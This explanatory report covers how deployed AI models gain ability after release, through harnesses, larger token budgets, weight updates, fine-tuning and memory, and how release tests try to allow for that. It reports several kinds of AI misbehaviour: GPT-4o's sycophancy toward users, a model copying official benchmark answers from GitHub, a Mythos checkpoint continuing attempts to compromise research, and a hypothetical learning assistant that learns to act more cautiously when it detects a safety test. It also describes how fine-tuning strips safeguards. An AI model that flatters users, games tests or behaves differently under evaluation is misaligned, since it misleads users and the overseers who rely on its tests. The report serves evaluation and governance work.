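The model itself still made a large difference. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. So the new model accounts for about 55 points of the difference, and the change of harness, together with a different effort setting, accounts for the other 37.

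Strands Agents claims an even larger effect for its open-source harness. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it shouldn't carry much weight until ARC Prize has checked it on the unpublished games.

### Other comparisons with the model held fixed

Scaffolds make an especially large difference in puzzle games that depend on remembering earlier moves, but they also matter in coding. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference as changing the model. The researchers believe this is common in long tasks, but they limit the claim to models of similar ability, and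 such models won't differ much in any scaffold.

Starace (2026) ran a more careful test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models the same questions in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop; a team of a planner, an actor and a rater; and a two-stage design that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart. This gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

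On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the structured designs, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. The team of three beat ReAct for all the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The scaffolds had somewhat different tools, and the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary use.

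A scaffold that helps one model can make another worse. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent tests that records cost as well as accuracy. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to one built for research helped some models and hurt others. In the strongest cases, a better scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, which widens access even when scores do not rise. But most of the study's comparisons used the same general scaffold as a baseline, and a different baseline would have given different gains.

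Some scaffold comparisons are too small to settle much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and finds that GPT-4o's success rate varies by up to 0.267, a difference of four tasks.

### Where a better harness adds little

METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference in performance between two of the best-known coding agents and simple test scaffolds, despite the work the agents' makers had put into them. It measured performance by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the test scaffold ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in the test scaffold Triframe. To check whether the differences were more than chance, it repeatedly drew new samples from its results. Claude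 Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens and the result barely changed, so running out of tokens probably wasn't the cause. A better explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check on the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Claude Code sometimes kept to a poor plan until the last item on its list. METR connected to the two products in a slightly rough way and didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex, but earlier checks with other models had also found no major improvement.

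Other work supports this. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests two models on investment-banking tasks in three open-source harnesses. The choice of harness had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collects scores on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of software repairs. GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 had a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6%. The survey also finds that complicated scaffolds generally do no better than simple ones with well-chosen tools.

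Newer models can sometimes do without an elaborate scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in mini-swe-agent, a bare scaffold that only runs commands. It solved 97.5% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. Across three open-weight models and three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements.

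Scores near 100% can hide differences, however, because there is little left to gain. This may explain why the survey found a narrow range for strong models while Starace found a wide one. Claude Opus routinely completed software repairs that GPT-4o had failed at, but it still had room to improve on the harder GAIA questions.

A tool can also raise a score without making a system better at the task. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that, with internet access, copied the official solutions to 351 programming tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The researchers also had to repair or remove 480 of the benchmark's 731 original tasks. Some of the score gaps between harnesses on the original benchmark, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, may therefore partly reflect faulty tasks or copied answers.

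### What decides the size of the gain

Scaffolds make the most difference when the weaker one lacks something the task needs, such as access to the model's earlier reasoning in a long game. METR compared sound scaffolds with one another and found almost no difference. Its result gives some support for testing ordinary programming with a simple, competent scaffold, but not with one that discards the model's reasoning. Testers also cannot assume that stronger models need less attention, because Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems with many tools to gain more from a better model, even as basic aids matter less.

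Nearly all this evidence concerns ordinary work. The closest thing to a direct test of safety is Gringras's study of 62,808 runs, cited by Starace. It found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmark results when the question format stayed the same. Such benchmarks may reveal little about attacks that take many steps. Goemans and colleagues point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in the autumn of 2025 by building a complex scaffold around it.

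A developer may not find the best scaffold before release, and once someone else finds it, the method can spread freely even if the developer keeps the weights private. According to Gundlach and colleagues, even the scaffold behind Claude Code, one of the most valuable in the industry, leaked by accident in March.

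## How more computation at the time of use raises performance

A scaffold lets a model take more steps, but someone has to pay for the computation behind each one. Before anyone seriously tried using more computation this way with language models, it had greatly improved performance in board games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, could choose a move immediately or first search through many possible continuations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives its final ratings as 3,055 without the search, which is roughly professional level, and 5,185 with it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

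### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone using a language model can put extra computation into one long attempt, in which the model works through intermediate steps, finds mistakes and changes course. They can instead run many separate attempts and pick the best result.

Before late 2024, letting a model work longer on a task rarely improved its results. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models in hacking tests lost track of their progress and failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Reinforcement learning changed this. During this training, the model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and its weights are adjusted to make successful reasoning more likely. Models trained this way can make good use of much longer chains of reasoning.

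OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, o1 at its high setting scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-4o. On difficult competition maths, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The added training took little compute, and Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount for additional ordinary training would have made almost no difference. The gain depended on starting with a strong model and retraining it, so the owner of an older model can't get the same result just by letting it run for longer.

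### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Many separate attempts can help even a model that is bad at the task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single attempt fails with probability 1−p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 2% and k = 100, this gives

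1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 0.87

If a model passes a test in 2% of attempts, a person who tries 100 times would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate, so here it would take 50. In AISI's hacking tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 50 of them would cost around $500.

The formula fails if attempts tend to go wrong for the same reason. A success rate of 2% may be an average over tasks of very different difficulty. If the model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, a hundred attempts at each task will solve about 98% of the easier half and none of the others, or 49% overall. If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others, extra attempts will not raise the success rate.

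Models do get stuck like this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers to each task. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models weren't told whether they were right, at least 92% of runs in maths, medicine and software repair ended that way.

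Starting afresh helps more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, the success rate rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs because each run had become too short.

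The formula's other weakness is that it counts a success even if nobody recognises it. A programmer can run a hundred versions of a program and keep the one that works, but someone with a hundred answers to an open medical question still has to find the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by only 9 when they didn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any answer in it was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

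Hacking is a difficult case for safety because the attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-guarded network, one clumsy attempt could make all the later ones harder.

### Scores at different token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than testers normally allow. The table shows how many points the models gained, on average, from tokens beyond each benchmark's usual budget. Where that budget is a range, the comparison starts from its upper end.

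| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

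The two software benchmarks gained little because testers already allow large token budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. Most of the gain comes at smaller budgets, which fits METR's finding that Claude Code did hardly better with 32 million tokens than with 8 million.

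On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the small usual budget, and more than 600 times as many tokens barely helped. AISI suggests that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and in a medical conversation there is no code to run. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while most of the newer ones kept improving.

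AISI has found few signs of a limit to how much a larger token budget improves models' hacking. On its short exercises, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling raises it by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on these exercises were still improving at 50 million.

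AISI also runs a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model has finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. A newer snapshot of it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports, and its performance leveled off before 100 million tokens, short of a perfect score.

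In both AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the model look as if it could handle only short ones. AISI estimates that a leading model with 2.5 million tokens has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours.

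The token limit also affects how fast the field seems to advance. AISI had estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months, based on runs of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

### What a release test can establish

If a model's score is still rising when a test reaches its token limit, the score shows only the minimum the model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer who had decided to add safeguards at 20% would release the same model without them after the shorter test and with them after the longer one.

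Testers also have to spread their budget more widely than attackers do. A tester needs many tasks and several runs of each to estimate a success rate, so a limit of 50 million tokens per run becomes expensive even at $10 a run. An attacker may care about only one target and can spend the whole budget on it. Ord's later report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), adds that this increases the number of models that could be dangerous if their weights were stolen.

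A larger budget makes a successful attack cheaper only up to a point. Irregular, a company that ran similar hacking tests alongside AISI, calculates the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows and eventually rises again, when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. A release test that stops too early misses the budget at which a successful attack is cheapest.

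That price will fall after release. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability falls by a factor of 73 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. It also tracks the cheapest model that reaches the score, which is usually a newer one, so the price of running the tested snapshot may fall much more slowly. This difference hardly matters to an attacker, who can use whichever model is cheapest. Ruling out an attack because it would cost $50,000 gives little reassurance if another model can do it for $1,000 a year later.

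### The argument over training-compute thresholds

Like the tools and fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues measured, extra inference can make a model below a training-compute threshold perform like one above it. Ord offers a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the American order of 2023. If someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four extra powers of ten, the exponent of its equivalent training compute rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 operations and run normally, which is above both thresholds. *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this loophole a "threshold decoupling gap".

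Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the real example of o1-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1. It beat many leading models at maths and programming, yet California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They add that training compute is getting harder to count. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, and a law would have to specify whether to count the computation used for that material and for failed training runs.

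Ord objects to fixing the threshold by adding inference compute to it, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how much each user spent. Ord instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to reason at length, but admits that this would be more complicated.

Ord's claims have become more cautious. In February 2025 he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance based on training compute, but by October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such governance. In the later report he also notes that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, in which case the gains in the 10,000-fold example would level off before the full increase.

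The strongest defence of the thresholds starts from that levelling off. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It compares published benchmark results by training compute and by tokens used. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and returns diminished in every period since reasoning models appeared. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as a factor of 25 (1.4 powers of ten), but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (about 1.2 powers of ten).

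Both figures imply roughly the same trade-off between training and inference that Ord assumed. With a factor of 0.7, a tenfold increase in training compute is worth an increase of 1.4 powers of ten in inference compute. The two sides therefore largely agree on how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training, but disagree about how far that replacement can go.

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence suggests that extra tokens can't take a small model very far on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every setting. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer-service work. If dangerous tasks resemble the harder test, a small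 model with a huge token budget is less of a threat than Ord's example implies.

More computation sometimes lets a weaker model match or beat a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with only 4 billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many attempts in a new way. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The levelling off of scores as models use more tokens may partly reflect the limits of the benchmarks, because a score can't exceed 100% and several of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks are exams on which leading models already do well. Scores in AISI's hacking tests, which matter more for safety, were mostly still rising. Ruiloba Portilla also finds that the number of tokens a model can use before its score peaks has generally grown.

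One part of the loophole may be closing by itself, because reasoning training counts toward a model's total training compute. This stage used little compute in 2024, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 that the amount was growing tenfold every few months and might account for much of a leading model's training within a year. By October 2025, Ord had reported that xAI used roughly as much compute on this stage of Grok 4 as on the first one, about 10^26 operations. A developer who uses that much compute for training crosses the threshold anyway.

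Lowering the threshold to close the remaining gap could bring universities and small firms under the rules. Suppose regulators want to allow for users who spend 100 times the usual inference compute. By Ord's rule, that is equivalent to using 25 times as much training compute, so the EU's threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to 4×10^23 operations. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size cost roughly $400,000, which many universities and small firms could afford. Sparing them was one reason for basing the threshold on compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that thresholds should serve only to select models for a closer look, while other rules, such as monitoring by cloud providers, should cover what happens when people run them.

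## How weights and memory change after release

Better harnesses and larger token budgets can raise performance while a model's weights stay the same. But developers also change the weights of products people already use, sometimes without changing the product's name, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further.

### When the developer updates a model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes such an update. OpenAI trains the model on sample answers, then has it write its own and scores them. The scores, called reward signals, reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

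In its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

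OpenAI's automated tests of the update before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

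Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update made GPT-4o better at anything dangerous, so a rule that required new tests only when a model gained dangerous abilities would not have applied. Users also couldn't tell from the name that the model had changed, since it was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and didn't announce it prominently. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

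### Two checkpoints called Mythos Preview

Different checkpoints of a model can also have different abilities. AISI tested two under the name Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed the simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the second in 6 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the second also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first had failed at Cooling Tower, though AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and not on the industrial equipment.

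AISI published results for a weaker checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and for a stronger one in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the weaker version was an internal checkpoint. Anthropic released the stronger one on April 7 to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Until AISI published its May results, anyone who relied on the first set would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using. The difference between the two sets of results is not evidence that Anthropic changed the weights after releasing them.

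Ten runs per checkpoint is also a very small sample. If the two were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Better evidence comes from an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. The early checkpoint scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The released checkpoint was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The difference between the checkpoints is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The index also mostly measures how well a model can exploit flaws, and much less how well it can find them.

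AISI does not explain what Anthropic changed between the two checkpoints. The second may have had more training or a different kind of training, and AISI does not say when Anthropic saved them. Regulators therefore cannot use the results to work out how much ability another week or month of training would add, which they would need to know to set a safety margin.

Behaviour can change between checkpoints too. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a set of forum notes, describes an Anthropic test in which the model could continue an attempt to compromise research. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. These may not be the two checkpoints that AISI tested. If they are, the model became better at hacking while one kind of misconduct became rarer, and a tester who repeated only one of the two tests would have got the wrong impression of the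 new version.

### When someone else trains the model further

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, regardless of who is legally responsible for the result. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its general abilities largely intact. It can also make the model better in a particular field.

Testing the model only as the developer releases it doesn't cover either possibility. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not have trained such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. The researchers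 used OpenAI's own training methods to produce one version for biology, with access to the web, and another for hacking, with access to a command line.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in its safety framework. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

One of the biology tests asks for long answers about how biological threats are made. The version meant for release scored zero because its safeguards made it refuse to answer, so its score did not measure what it knew. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had given it extra training for this task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on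 the other three. The fine-tuned version and o3 were about equal on average on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues note that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, and that most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This fits METR's tentative conclusion from its 2024 experiment that outsiders can add little to a well-trained agent.

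The researchers also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone using their own machines to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in either field. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

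The study may still have underestimated what an attacker could do, because its training sets were fairly small and its scaffolds were simple. It also tested a near-final checkpoint, although it describes that checkpoint's abilities as similar to the released model's.

OpenAI's second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that other open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology. The researchers did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated them, which means the real gap was, if anything, smaller than the one they measured. But the size of the gap also depended on what other companies had released by then. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Two stronger Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the study, and gpt-oss was no longer a significant advance over what was available.

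This reasoning can go wrong when every developer uses it. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the increases may add up to a dangerous level of capability. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend judging a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

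The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. The model runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people alter and redistribute them.

A downloaded copy works without any connection to OpenAI. The company could remove the files from its pages, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines, and any of those people could upload them again. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add safeguards or revoke access after release. By contrast, it could replace the faulty version of GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user in about a day because the model ran on computers it controlled.

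A test before an open release therefore has to cover a much longer period. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the best training methods it had in August 2025, but someone with a copy can apply the methods of 2027 to the same weights and may get results that the study could not. OpenAI could repeat its test with those methods, but could do little about a bad result except warn people.

Open release makes later testing easier for outsiders, who can examine the exact weights that others have downloaded, even after the developer has lost interest in them.

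### Notes that change while the weights stay the same

Much like Claude Code, ChatGPT remembers things about its users by loading stored notes, without changing the model's weights. Users can delete a note that causes problems.

Such notes still affect what the system does. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Notes can also extend what an agent can do. An agent that spends forty steps working out how a company's database is organised can write the answer down and start from there next time, so a job that used to exceed its token budget may now fit. Release tests normally start with empty memory, so they can miss both the harm and the benefit of notes that build up over months.

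### What would change if models learned in use

In continual learning, a model's weights would change during use. The main obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) adds that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so the model could forget that too. Goemans and colleagues also worry that malicious users could feed a learning model bad data.

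The commercial reasons for continual learning are nevertheless strong. For example, programmers would like a model to learn from their corrections instead of repeating the same mistake. But according to the Oxford essay, as of January 2026 leading models did not yet have continual learning at scale and were still fairly far from it.

The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Its behaviour changes without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users, most of them also with good reasons, object when it refuses requests, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

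The second of these changes resembles what happened to GPT-4o, when training on users' approval helped make the model too agreeable. But OpenAI trained that update separately, tested it before launch and kept the old version so that it could switch back. With continual learning, the same kind of training could change the model every day, with no obvious point for a review.

The essay expects five parts of current AI governance to fail or become much harder:

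| Part of governance | Today, with frozen weights | If weights changed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Can cover the weights that people will use until the next update | Describe weights that people no longer use |
| Model cards | Can stay accurate for one version | Go out of date as the model learns |
| Version names | Can refer to one exact snapshot | No natural point at which a new version begins |
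| Investigating an incident | Investigators can examine the weights that were in use | The cause may lie in the original training, later learning or both |
| Outside audits | One audit can cover one version | Auditors need continuing access to the weights and the training data |

This comparison is somewhat too favourable to frozen models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats a test of a frozen model as valid until the next version, but a new harness or a larger token budget can already make the test out of date before then. Continual learning would make this problem much worse.

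The problem with version names may be easier to solve than the essay suggests, at least when all customers share one model. The developer could save a snapshot every night, name it and test it. But if each customer's copy learned separately, there would be as many versions as customers, and nobody could test them all thoroughly.

A model tested continuously might also learn from the tests how to pass them. A developer could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but would have to repeat the tests on a new copy as the live model changed.

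The essay suggests that developers could log everything a model learns in use, or keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. They could also be required to retest a model once it had moved a certain distance from its tested state. None of these remedies is fully developed, and the last depends on measuring the right kind of distance. General benchmark scores would be a poor measure, because OpenAI found in its work on gpt-oss that a model can lose its safeguards while those scores hardly change.

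## How release tests try to allow for later gains

As long as a model's weights stay fixed between updates, testers can try to allow for what people will later do with them. They first decide whose misuse worries them and what resources those people have. They then get the model to perform as well as those people could get it to, estimate what their testing missed, and add a safety margin for gains before the next test. Finally, they compare the result with the level of ability they consider dangerous.

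METR's example protocol (2024) is an early and unusually complete version of this procedure. It covers AI systems that could do serious harm on their own, for instance by breaking into a network and taking over its machines. METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the large developers in the Forum test their models.

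### Choosing the attacker

Testers can't find the most a model could ever do, because someone can always spend more on tokens or build another harness. Goemans and colleagues write that developers increasingly ask what a person or group could get out of the model with given resources and time. The same snapshot needs different tests for different people or groups. A student with a free weekend might try jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) copied from a public forum. A criminal group with good programmers and six months might build its own harness and, if it had the weights, fine-tune the model.

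The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises testers to match their effort to what likely attackers could realistically achieve, given their money and the other tools they could use instead. Experts then identify a bottleneck, a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, and testers check whether the model supplies it. If novices using the model still perform far below expert level at that skill, the developer can argue that the model doesn't remove the bottleneck.

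This argument weakens after release. The Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones, and that two models could each supply what the other lacks. Attackers also get better tools without having to develop them, since the criminal group's harness may be a free download a year later, when the student can use it too.

Testers also have less time than attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the model is available. According to the Forum, bottleneck tests of a model near a danger level take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. A company's testers also cannot imitate a government with secret data. Goemans and colleagues suggest building some tests with national security agencies, but warn that the results would be hard to apply to anyone else's secret data.

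### Getting the model to do its best

METR (2024) published elicitation guidance with its protocol that explains how to test a model when time is short. Testers use one set of tasks to improve the model's performance and keep a separate set for the final test. They give the model the best harness they have and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. They then read the records of failed attempts and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

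| Kind of failure | Examples | What testers do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a bug cuts off the instructions; the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left | Fix the problem and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
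| Trade-off: a fix for one task may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and count what remains as failure |

METR counts a refusal as a success because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it, so the refusal reveals little about what the model could do for a determined user. Such refusals are why gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test. The Forum reports that some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing.

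Testers can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. An outsider can then read the records and check how the testers sorted the failures, which matters because a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score. METR therefore treats it as a warning sign if the score drops after testers discard or repeat faulty runs. Poor results on easy tasks are another warning sign, since they suggest that the testers haven't brought out the model's full ability.

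At the end, the testers sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, METR would later check how well the margin predicted real gains, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what people achieved.

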